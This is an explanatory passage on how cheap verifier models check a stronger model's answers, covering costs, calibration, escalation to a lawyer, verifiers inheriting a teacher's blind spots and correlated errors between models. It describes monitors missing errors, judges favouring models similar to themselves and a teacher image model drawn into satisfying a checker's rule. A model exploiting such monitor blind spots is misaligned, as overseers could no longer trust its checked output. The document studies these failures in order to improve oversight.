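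The thresholds depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose a lawyer's check costs $20, acting on a wrong answer costs $400, and throwing away a correct answer costs $100. (These prices are invented too.) For an answer with a score of *w*:

- accepting it has an expected cost of $400 × (1 − *w*)
- rejecting it has an expected cost of $100 × *w*
- sending it to the lawyer costs $20

Accepting is cheapest when *w* is above 0.95, and rejecting is cheapest when *w* is below 0.20. Between those scores, the lawyer's check costs less than the expected loss from a mistake.

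This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 97% of the answers with a score of 0.97 are correct. If only 85% of them are correct, the system will still accept them all, at an expected cost of $60 each, even though a lawyer's check would have cost $20.

To be useful, a verifier must also give many scores close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. A verifier that scored every answer 0.90 would be perfectly calibrated for the company's first model, because 90% of that model's answers are correct. But every answer would fall between the thresholds and go to the lawyer, so the verifier would save nothing.

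Verifiers' scores are often badly calibrated, so one method adjusts the thresholds during use instead of assuming calibration. The user sets a target for each error rate, such as 15%. When the stronger check finds a wrong answer, the accept threshold rises if the answer scored above it and falls by a smaller amount if the answer scored below it. With these step sizes, the threshold settles where about 15% of wrong answers score above it. The reject threshold works the same way with correct answers.

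The system must also send a small random share of accepted answers to the stronger check, or the threshold could stay too low indefinitely. If it audits one accepted answer in ten, each error it finds moves the threshold ten times as far, to make up for errors in the answers it didn't audit.

In tests on small sudoku puzzles, using the strong check on every step solved 44.2% and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The method saved fewer checks on the hardest competition mathematics problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less informative. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

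Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay near their targets whatever questions arrive, but the guarantee is loose at the company's scale. At 95% confidence, with 1,000 wrong answers and an audit of one accepted answer in ten, one term in their bound adds about 30 percentage points to the target. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions, so the verifier could miss far more errors in leases than in supply contracts.

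*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method with OMVV, a system that picks one of two small verifiers for each answer. Over time, it more often picks the one that combines low cost with scores close to the truth. In the paper's units, a strong check has a cost of 1, compared with 0.1 for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 3 billion.

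In tests on four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, OMVV met the 20% target for both error rates on every set. The earlier method, using either small verifier alone, missed the false-acceptance target on every set, with rates between 26% and 84%. This is consistent with the looseness of the guarantee.

The choice of verifier may not explain OMVV's success. The small verifiers' scores were not very informative, averaging about 0.83 even for wrong answers to the mathematics problems. OMVV combined these scores with a count of how many of the checked model's five answers to the same question agreed. The contract company would have to pay for extra answers to get this count.

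The reported savings are also doubtful. On the mathematics problems, OMVV's average cost per answer was 0.308, including 0.195 for strong checks, which leaves 0.113 for the two small verifiers. But Hajihashemi and Shen report that OMVV chose the smaller of the two 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% on hard ones, which implies that the small verifiers cost at least 0.145. Unless the figures come from different runs, the total was at least 0.34, about the same as using the larger verifier alone.

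### What the whole arrangement costs

The running cost per question is:

*cost* = *answer* + *cheap check* + *escalation rate* × *strong check*

Suppose an answer costs the company 5 cents, the small verifier's check costs half a cent, and a lawyer checks every flagged answer for $20 each. With the first model, the escalation rate is 10.5%, so the cost per question is $0.05 + $0.005 + 0.105 × $20, or about $2.16, almost all of it for the lawyer. The table adds the harm from undetected errors, at $400 each, and assumes that the lawyer always finds the correct answer.

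| 10,000 questions, first model | No checking | Verifier, then lawyer | Lawyer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked model | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Small verifier | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Lawyer | $0 | $21,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm from remaining errors | $400,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Total | $400,500 | $181,550 | $200,500 |

The verifier saves the company a great deal compared with not checking, but only about 9% compared with having the lawyer check everything. Making the verifier cheaper to run would hardly help. Even the large reduction in computation that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for Weaver would lower only the $50 cost of running it. False rejections matter more, since each percentage point added to their rate sends another 90 correct answers to the lawyer, which costs $1,800.

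The table leaves out the cost of labelling. Testing the verifier on 100 wrong answers takes about 1,000 labels, which cost $20,000 at the lawyer's usual price. That is more than the $18,950 the company saves on its first 10,000 questions, so the company breaks even only after about 10,600 questions. If training needs another 1,000 labels, both the labelling cost and the number of questions needed to break even double. These figures also exclude the time spent building and retraining the verifier.

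With the better model, the verifier and lawyer together would cost $78,950, including the harm from remaining errors, compared with $120,500 for no checking. The verifier is still worth using even though only 22% of its flags are right, because the lawyer's review costs about $92 for each error found and each error would do $400 of harm. But finding 100 of this model's errors for a test takes about 3,300 labels, which would cost $66,000. The company would have to check about 16,000 questions to save that much.

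Published savings usually cover only the running cost, and they depend heavily on what the system is compared with. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap verifier, Jev, checks claims and sends 29.9% of them to a much larger model. The system costs 61 times as much as Jev alone. This implies that the larger model costs about 200 times as much per check as Jev, so the system costs about 30% as much as checking every claim with the larger model.

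With the extra spending, the false-acceptance rate fell from 23.2% to 19.2%, which the paper calls marginally significant. Overall accuracy rose by 0.83 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Escalating to a stronger model costs much less than escalating to a lawyer. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered grade-school mathematics problems and then rated its confidence in a separate call. GPT-6.1 Sol took over when the rating was too low. Together they got 97.95% of 1,319 problems right, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone. The combination cost less than half as much as Sol alone, including every answer, check and escalation.

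In the same study, Sol was less accurate on the escalated problems than on the full set because the escalated ones were harder. A forecast based on Sol's average accuracy therefore overestimated the combination's accuracy at 98.92%, which implied only about half as many errors as it actually made. The contract company could similarly underestimate the cost of its lawyer, since flagged questions may take longer than average and cost more than $20 each.

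A verifier can also reduce the cost of estimating how often the checked model is right, because the company can combine many cheap verdicts with a few human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the break-even price that a human label must exceed for the verifier to save money. If the verifier is too unreliable, it doesn't save money however much a human label costs.

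Labelled data is still needed after the verifier goes into use. Rajput and colleagues built a system that trained on its verifier's corrections, and its recorded error rate stayed at 3% while the true rate reached 32%. They recommend regular checks on a small sample with known correct answers.

The company's frozen model can't drift like this. But if the company retrains the verifier on the verifier's past verdicts, every wrong answer the verifier accepted will be labelled correct in the training data. Auditing 500 accepted answers from the first model would cost $10,000 and find about 22 errors, which the company could label as wrong and use for training.

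## Errors too subtle for a small verifier

A verifier may miss an error because it isn't capable enough to recognise it, even if it has none of the checked model's habits. For example, a small verifier might read both clause 12 and the amendment and still not work out that one replaces the other. Renting a better model to answer the questions doesn't solve this, because the errors the better model still makes are harder to spot.

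### Why strong models' errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues provide the fullest evidence. They had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions and judge answers from all 15. The questions, drawn from 12 benchmarks, were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 problems that required reasoning about a text. Each model attempted each question 64 times, and the share of correct attempts measured the question's difficulty. The verifiers then wrote critiques and verdicts on a sample of the answers, half of them right and half wrong where possible.

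Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers to easy questions than to hard ones, but the share of errors they caught did not vary clearly with difficulty. They rejected more correct answers to hard questions partly because they tend to compare an answer with one they have worked out themselves. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. Another model searched GPT-4o's critiques for such mistakes and found them in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems.

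On multiple-choice questions, this tendency can make a verifier worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, which gives a *J* of −0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers scored below chance on the hardest text-reasoning questions.

The strength of the answering model mainly affected whether verifiers caught its errors. Qwen2.5-72B caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors despite having more than twice as many parameters, so a verifier can miss most of a smaller model's errors.

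Two solutions to the same problem show how a verifier can catch one error but miss a subtler one. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The answer is 26/36, because the sum is even if both pick odd primes or if both pick 2. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the odd sums and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, and the rest of its solution followed consistently from that mistake to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd.

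The verifier could solve this problem, but it didn't use that ability when it read a tidy solution. "Thirty days" is a similar error. The answer's statements about clause 12 are all accurate, but the answer is wrong because of what it leaves out.

Zhou and colleagues also had a model sort 98,782 wrong answers by whether they contained obvious flaws, such as contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes or a missing final answer. These flaws were less common in the wrong answers of stronger models, so a verifier that relies on them will catch fewer errors each time the checked model improves. The pattern held when the verifier had 235 billion parameters, when the verifier was told to solve the problem first, and when two Qwen3 models reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

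### When a small verifier does as well as a large one

The benefit of a more capable verifier depends on how difficult the questions are. On mathematics problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, verifiers' accuracy in judging answers rose almost linearly with their ability to solve problems. On problems that the models solved only 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% (*J* = 0.3). Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 percentage points.

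Zhou and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B verified answers about as well as GPT-4o on the hardest problems, on the easiest ones, and when the answers came from a strong model. But neither verifier helped much in these cases. Discarding the answers they rejected raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. In text reasoning, both caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught slightly more than GPT-4o. If the company finds that its small verifier matches a large one, it should check whether both are failing.

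Verification helped weak and medium-strength models most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 percentage points without a verifier and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o checked both. On the same problems, the small Qwen3-4B scored 95.4% when GPT-4o checked it, about the same as GPT-4o answering alone (95.2%). GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per answer when checking and 482 when answering. Having a large model check a small one is the reverse of the contract company's arrangement, and it may suit a company that can run a small model itself.

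The olympiad study by Pandit and colleagues is closer to the contract case because it includes small verifiers checking much larger models, such as GPT-5. Going by the published percentages, 158 of the 200 solutions contained at least one wrong step and 42 were entirely correct. In the table, a verifier rejects a solution if it marks any step as wrong.

| Verifier | Parameters | False acceptance | False rejection | *J* |
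|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 69.6% | 19.0% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 42.4% | 2.4% | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 22.8% | 9.5% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 83.5% | 2.4% | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 68.4% | 9.5% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | Not public | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.79 |

Model size predicts these results poorly. Qwen3-8B caught far more flawed solutions than Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times as large. The Qwen3 and gpt-oss models reason at length before answering. Verifiers that are better at solving very hard problems also tend to rank higher. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum problem-solving ability before it can judge solutions.

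The table also overstates the verifiers' accuracy, because a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it objects to the wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to name the first wrong step, it was right for only 23% of the flawed solutions. In one typical miss, a verifier with 36 billion parameters accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single value and then treated it as true in general.

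### What a stronger verifier costs

Rajput and colleagues varied the checked model and the verifier separately. In one experiment, they kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier while Qwen2.5 models of six sizes answered 300 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The false-acceptance rate was 12% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% for the model with 14 billion. The rates for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were too close to tell apart.

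Some of this increase may come from faulty labels. The largest model apparently got 67 of the 300 problems wrong, or 22%, although its developer, Alibaba, has reported an error rate of about 4% on this benchmark. A program marked the answers by looking for an exact match, so it may have marked some correct answers as wrong, which would inflate the false-acceptance rate. As the models improved, these answers would make up a larger share of the supposed errors, so the measured rate would rise even if the verifier missed no more real errors than before. A person could check this by reading the 67 answers.

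This problem is less likely to affect Zhou and colleagues' results, because they rechecked answers with several programs and two language models and compared answering models on the same problems. They found the same trend, so it is probably real, but the rise from 12% to 55% is not a reliable measure of its size.

In a second experiment, Rajput and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B as the checked model, gave it 200 harder competition problems, and varied the verifier. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, GPT-5 mini accepted 9%, and GPT-4.1 accepted 5%. There were only about 78 wrong answers, too few to tell whether GPT-4.1 catches more errors than GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers and only 39% were wrong.

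Rajput and colleagues conclude that a stronger verifier cancels the savings from using a cheap model, because every rejected question goes to an expensive model. But even a perfect verifier would have escalated 39% of the questions. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 74 errors and wrongly rejected about 18 of the 122 correct answers, a false-rejection rate of 15%. Most escalations were therefore due to the checked model's mistakes, not to an overly strict verifier.

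A stronger verifier can also be worth its price when errors do a lot of harm. Suppose the contract company switched to a verifier that has GPT-4.1's error rates and costs 5 cents per check, ten times as much as its current one. With the company's first model, which gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, the new verifier would catch 950 errors and wrongly reject 1,350 correct answers. The lawyer's cost would rise from $21,000 to $46,000, but the harm from remaining errors would fall from $160,000 to $20,000, and the total would fall from $181,550 to $67,000.

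Those error rates may not carry over to contracts. GPT-4.1 was probably much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model it checked, and the same is true of most pairs in this study. When GPT-4.1 judged the olympiad solutions, which came from stronger models, it accepted 80% of the flawed ones. The models in both studies also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer small verifiers may do better, but the models they check have improved too.

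### Errors that the system's own records hide

If the verifier can't recognise an error, any report based on its verdicts will leave that error out. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is:

*undetected error* = *q* × *β*

Here *q* is the checked model's error rate and *β* is the verifier's false-acceptance rate. For the company's first model, wrong answers that the verifier accepts make up 10% × 40%, or 4%, of all answers. If the company used the verifier to estimate the accuracy of the accepted answers, the estimate would be 100%, because the verifier has already accepted them all.

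This explains the gap between recorded and true error in Rajput and colleagues' system. GPT-4o mini checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to grade-school problems, and a stronger model's answers replaced the ones it rejected. The recorded error rate was about 3%, presumably mostly from these replacements, but according to the answer key, 14% to 32% of the answers that reached the user were wrong.

The 32% figure comes from the version that kept retraining the checked model on the replacement answers. This retraining made the model worse, partly because it stopped producing answers in the required format. When Rajput and colleagues left the model frozen, as in the contract case, the true error rate stayed near 13%. The gap for a frozen model is therefore closer to fourfold than tenfold, and it is subject to the same doubt about the answer key. The retraining result also comes from a single run, and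 another run might turn out differently. The comparisons of models and verifiers involved no training, so they don't have this weakness.

They also worked out what would happen if retraining did improve the model. Only errors that the verifier catches lead to corrections, so training removes those and leaves the others largely alone. In their simplified model, the error rate ends at:

*final error* = *q*<sub>0</sub>*β*<sub>0</sub> − *γ* × *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *β*<sub>0</sub>)

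The subscript 0 marks the rates before training. The term *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *β*<sub>0</sub>) is the share of answers that contain errors the verifier catches, and *γ* measures how much correcting those errors also corrects the ones it misses. If *γ* is zero, all the missed errors remain.

In a simulation with a small artificial classifier, *q*<sub>0</sub> was 43.8% and *β*<sub>0</sub> was 76.4%, so undetected errors started at about 33% of all answers. After eight rounds of training, the true error rate was 24.9%, while the verifier's estimate was 4.6%. This corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.83. But Rajput and colleagues calculated *γ* from the result, so the result's agreement with the formula doesn't test the formula. The simulated verifier also accepted everything on a fixed set of inputs, whereas a real verifier's misses depend on what the checked model writes.

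### Where checking is easier than solving

The usual reply is that a small verifier doesn't need to be as capable as the model it checks because checking is easier than solving. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this argument to chains of deductions, where a solver has to find a chain that works and a verifier only has to check each step. This is useful for catching invalid steps but less useful when a solution leaves out a case or a document, because every step can be valid and the conclusion still wrong.

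The evidence supports the reply for some tasks. Across the nine problem sets Lu and colleagues used, checking had the clearest advantage in sudoku, logic puzzles, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics. Its advantage was smaller in common-sense questions, social science and specialised natural science.

Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) also fell into the less favourable group. There is a shortcut for checking such a product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. Freivalds, a computer scientist, showed in the 1970s that multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers exposes a wrong product with high probability and takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. The models' poor results suggest that they didn't use this shortcut. An easier check doesn't help a verifier that solves the problem again, as many of those that Zhou and colleagues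 studied did.

Results conflict for factual questions. *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier study that found no advantage for checking on a set of general-knowledge questions. Its own experiments, which trained models on invented facts, found an advantage, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training. A small verifier may therefore recognise a fact it couldn't recall, but not one it has never encountered, such as a supplier's notice period.

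The evidence is more favourable to small models when the verifier is given the relevant document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models judge claims from LLM-AggreFact, the collection of documents and claims that Rao and colleagues used to test ThinknCheck. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Access to the document raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by about two.

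ThinknCheck, with only 1 billion parameters, scored 78.1% on the same collection. The comparison is loose because ThinknCheck had trained on similar examples and the two studies may not have used exactly the same claims. Still, it suggests that a small verifier can compare a claim with a text almost as well as a large one.

The similar scores may not hold for current models, because the collection dates from 2024 or earlier and its errors are probably easier to spot than a current model's. The scores could also be similar because some of the human labels are wrong or debatable, which would limit every verifier to about the same score. The contract company would learn more by testing a small and a large verifier on the same hundred errors from its own model.

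### Whether training narrows the gap

Training on critiques clearly makes small models better verifiers, but the evidence that it helps them catch a strong model's errors is weaker. ThinkPRM's large gains came on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions that, according to Pandit and colleagues, came from weak to medium-strength models. Zhang and colleagues' verifier did help a larger model, but on grade-school problems.

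Verifiers that do well on ProcessBench can do badly on stronger models' work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step-level verifier trained for mathematics, scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. The olympiad errors were probably subtler, but that study also marked more strictly, counting a step as wrong if it lacked enough justification. Verifiers of this kind typically learn only whether a step could lead to the right answer.

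The olympiad results also allow a rough comparison between trained and untrained models. The 7-billion-parameter version of this step-level verifier accepted 18% of the flawed solutions and rejected 56% of the correct ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B accepted 70% and rejected 19%, respectively. The trained verifier's *J* was 0.26 instead of 0.11, so training had made it much stricter but only somewhat better at distinguishing correct solutions from flawed ones. This is only indirect evidence about distillation, because the two models started with different mathematical training and the trained verifier learned to give scores without writing critiques.

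Letting a small verifier reason for longer may help more. Pandit and colleagues tested how well gpt-oss-20B judged individual steps, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Its score rose from 59.7 at its low reasoning setting to 70.9 at its high setting. The larger gpt-oss-120B, which is six times the size, scored 61.5 at its low setting. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the small model barely improved its score. The company could therefore try a longer critique before switching to a larger verifier, although a longer critique also takes more computation.

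A direct test would measure how many of a strong model's real errors a small verifier catches before and after it trains on critiques. The company can run this test itself, since it already needs about a hundred of its model's errors to measure false acceptance. It should also record the false-rejection rate both times, in case the verifier has only become stricter.

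## Errors the verifier shares with the model it checks

A verifier capable of recognising an error may still accept it because it makes the same mistake as the model it checks. If both models overlook amendments, the checked model will give the unamended answer, "thirty days", and the verifier will approve it. A longer critique won't help if the verifier never looks at the amendment.

A verifier can share an error with the model it checks for two reasons. It may learn the error from its teacher, which is most likely to matter when the teacher is the checked model itself. Or the two models may develop the same error separately, perhaps because they trained on much the same text. Choosing a different teacher can deal with the first problem but may do little about the second.

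### How a verifier inherits its teacher's mistakes

A teacher's consistent mistakes do more harm than its random ones, which mostly cancel out over many examples. Suppose the student sees several examples of one kind of contract and learns whichever verdict the teacher gave most often. On ordinary contracts, the teacher gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. When a side letter changes the notice period, the teacher overlooks the letter 80% of the time and accepts "thirty days". The table shows the chance that the student learns the wrong verdict.

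| Training examples of that kind | Random mistakes (10% of verdicts) | Overlooked side letters (80% of verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 25 | Less than 0.0001% | 99.96% |

More data removes the random mistakes but makes the consistent one more common. The teacher accounts for the side letter one time in five, while a student with 25 examples almost never does. A student that learned the teacher's probabilities instead would give "thirty days" a score of 0.8, and the company would still accept the answer if its threshold were below 0.8.

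The teacher's systematic errors do more harm when the checked model makes the same ones. Suppose 600 of the checked model's 1,000 errors come from overlooked amendments. If the same model is the teacher and overlooks those amendments again when it judges, the verifier may learn to accept all 600 errors, which would make its false-acceptance rate at least 60%. Another teacher might read amendments correctly but miscount working days. The verifier would learn to make that mistake too, but if only 50 of the 1,000 errors involve working days, it would add at most five percentage points to the false-acceptance rate.

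### Correcting a biased teacher

Filtering the teacher's verdicts against ground truth, as in ThinkPRM's training, removes examples that teach a mistake. Statisticians have also looked for ways to learn from a biased teacher without copying its bias. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a teacher that learns from examples with known answers and a student that has to make predictions for other inputs, whose answers nobody has supplied. In ordinary distillation, which they call soft matching, the student copies the teacher's predictions. In their alternative, the teacher predicts the student's errors:

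1. The student makes predictions for the examples with known answers.
2. Subtracting the known answers from these predictions gives the student's errors, or residuals.
3. The teacher learns to predict the residuals and estimates the student's errors on the other inputs.
4. The student corrects its predictions by these estimates, and the process repeats.

If a teacher always reports 80% of the true value and the true value is 10, a student that copies the teacher will settle on 8, however many examples it sees. With the residual method, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −10, which the teacher estimates as −8, so the student moves up to 8. The remaining error is −2, which the teacher estimates as −1.6, so the student moves to 9.6. The next step takes it to 9.92, and it keeps getting closer to 10.

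Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the two methods can differ this sharply when both models use kernel ridge regression, a technique for fitting smooth curves that deliberately shrinks its estimates. They construct problems where, with *n* labelled examples, the average squared errors satisfy:

*error from matching* ≥ *c*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sup>2</sup>

*error from the residual method* ≤ *c*<sub>0</sub>*R*<sup>2</sup> × (*σ*<sup>2</sup> ÷ *nR*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2*β*/(2*α*+1)</sup>

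Here *R* limits the size of the function the models are trying to learn, *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the noise in the labels, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* describe how much fine detail matters for the labelled and unlabelled inputs. The first bound doesn't contain *n*, so more data can't reduce the error from matching below it. Tuning the student can't either. If *α* and *β* are both 1, using a thousand times as many labelled examples makes the second bound a hundred times smaller. No other method could improve at a faster rate on these problems.

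The residual method still needs known answers to calculate the student's errors. It also retrains the teacher in every round, which the contract company can't do with a model it rents. And the teacher has to detect at least part of each error. If the teacher in the numerical example reported 0% of the true value, the student would never move from its starting point. Likewise, a teacher that can't recognise a side letter at all wouldn't help the student find one.

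Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, adapt the idea to language models with a method called IterCaL. It suits a company that has ground truth for some questions, such as those about supply contracts, but needs a student for others, such as those about leases. In each round, IterCaL takes a labelled question and compares the teacher's next token with the student's at the same point in an answer. A third model picks one of the two tokens and completes the answer, and a checker scores the result. IterCaL uses the score to adjust a copy of the teacher, then trains the student to match the adjusted copy on the unlabelled questions.

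The student provably approaches the best performance possible for a model of its kind if the same adjustments are right for both sets of questions. If the two sets need different adjustments, the guarantee includes an extra error that grows with the mismatch and with the length of the answers. So labels on supply contracts would fix the verifier's handling of leases only if the teacher makes the same kind of errors on both.

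Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a yes-or-no judge and eight questions. The teacher is ideal on six of them. On the other two it leans slightly towards "yes", with probabilities of 56% and 53%, although the answer to one of them is "no". The student must use a single probability of "yes" for each of two groups of four questions. The best possible student would use 62% for the first group and 50% for the second. A student that matches the teacher uses 58% and 57%, which loses nearly all the difference between the groups.

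Expected accuracy is 51.9% for the matching student and 53.1% for the best one. More training can't close this gap, but it is small. The example proves that matching can leave a permanent error, even when the teacher is better than any possible student, but it doesn't show how large the error would be in practice. Hu and colleagues ran no experiments with language models. IterCaL also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide.

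### An experiment with images

More direct evidence of inheritance comes from image generation. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on images from a teacher. The teacher was a version of the same model with extra training in counting and placing objects. A verifier chose which of the teacher's images the student would learn from. This verifier, a "box checker", finds a box around each object and compares the boxes' positions.

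Overall, filtering images with the box checker improved the student. It scored 90.5 out of 100 on new counting and position prompts after training on images the checker had accepted. After training on unfiltered images for the same 1,000 prompts, it scored 84.8, about the same as the teacher's 85.4.

Given the prompt "a cup on top of a book", the box checker tests whether the cup is above the book but not whether the two are touching, so it accepts a cup floating in mid-air. The teacher's extra training had rewarded it for satisfying a rule of this kind, and the teacher often drew floating objects. On prompts that call for physical contact, it scored 77.3, compared with 94.0 for the original model.

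To find out when the blind spot matters, Wang and colleagues took "on top of" training images from either the teacher or the original model and filtered them with either the box checker or a stricter verifier, which used Gemini to confirm that the objects touched. The stricter verifier raised the student's contact score from 84.2 to 89.9 when the images came from the teacher, but brought no gain when they came from the original model. The box checker therefore did harm only when the teacher often made the error that the checker couldn't catch.

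They then varied the number of bad examples by replacing some of the 119 "on top of" images in the strictly checked set with floating ones that the box checker had accepted. Replacing 28%, 55% and 82% of the 119 lowered the contact score from 89.9 to 84.1, 81.8 and 76.1. At 82%, floating images made up only 9.8% of all the training images, but the contact score fell by 13.8 points. The score for counting and position changed by no more than one point, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the damage.

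The 9.8% figure overstates how fragile the student was, because floating images were by then 82% of its examples of "on top of". It still scored 76.1 on contact, much better than the simple student in the table above would have done. It presumably kept some of what it knew before this training. A small language model that has already read many contracts might likewise keep some of its ability to notice amendments, whatever its teacher does.

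The experiment is better evidence for how inheritance works than for how large the effect would be in text. The student drew pictures rather than judging answers, and the verifier selected training data rather than checking predictions in use. Other AI models, not people, scored the contact images, and each condition in the contact experiments had only three training runs. Still, the contract company could easily make the same mistake. If it filtered the teacher's critiques with a program that checks only whether the quoted clause exists, a critique that quotes clause 12 accurately but ignores the amendment would always pass.

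### Shared errors without a shared teacher

Two language models also make many of the same errors when neither is known to have learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

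This matters most for a verifier that solves the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. For such a verifier:

*false-acceptance rate* = *w* × *s*

Here *w* is how often the verifier's own answer is also wrong when the checked model's answer is wrong, and *s* is how often those two wrong answers match. If *w* is 50%, the false-acceptance rate is about 17% when *s* is 33%, and 30% when *s* is 60%. On the contract question *s* could be close to 100%, because a model that misses the amendment will find "thirty days" in clause 12.

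Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.6 in the second, after adjusting for other features such as accuracy. In the same analysis, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points in the first dataset and 5 in the second. Accuracy therefore mattered more than sharing a developer in the first dataset.

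Some of this agreement, especially among accurate models, may come from wrong answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer to a mislabelled question count as sharing an error.

It is also hard to be sure that two models are unrelated. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

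Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

*similarity* = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) ÷ (1 − *expected agreement*)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. If both get 80% of four-option questions right, they should agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is about 0.28. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

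Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher among the more accurate models. They left out pairs from the same developer to limit the influence of distillation, but some could remain because a developer can train on text from another developer's model.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. The marks cover both right and wrong answers, so they don't directly measure how often a judge accepts a wrong one.

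Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked more directly at acceptance of wrong answers. They counted how often two models failed the same question and subtracted the number of joint failures they would expect given each model's failure rate on questions of that difficulty. They gave easy questions more weight because two good models both failing an easy question is more suspicious than both failing a hard one.

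Among 18 models from six families, pairs that shared more failures tended to be more biased towards endorsing each other's wrong answers. The correlation was about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and about 0.45 on a mathematics benchmark, so shared failures leave much of the variation in this bias unexplained.

### Checking relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and measured how much a verifier raises the share of correct answers. The gain was largest when the verifier checked a model from another family, smaller within a family and smallest when a model checked itself, as one would expect if related models share more errors. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

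Family labels are only a rough guide to shared errors, however. A verifier also accepted more wrong answers from models in other families when their solutions were similar to its own. The study counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba makes both, and did the same with a base model and its further-trained version. Some pairs it counted as unrelated therefore had a common origin, which probably made the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

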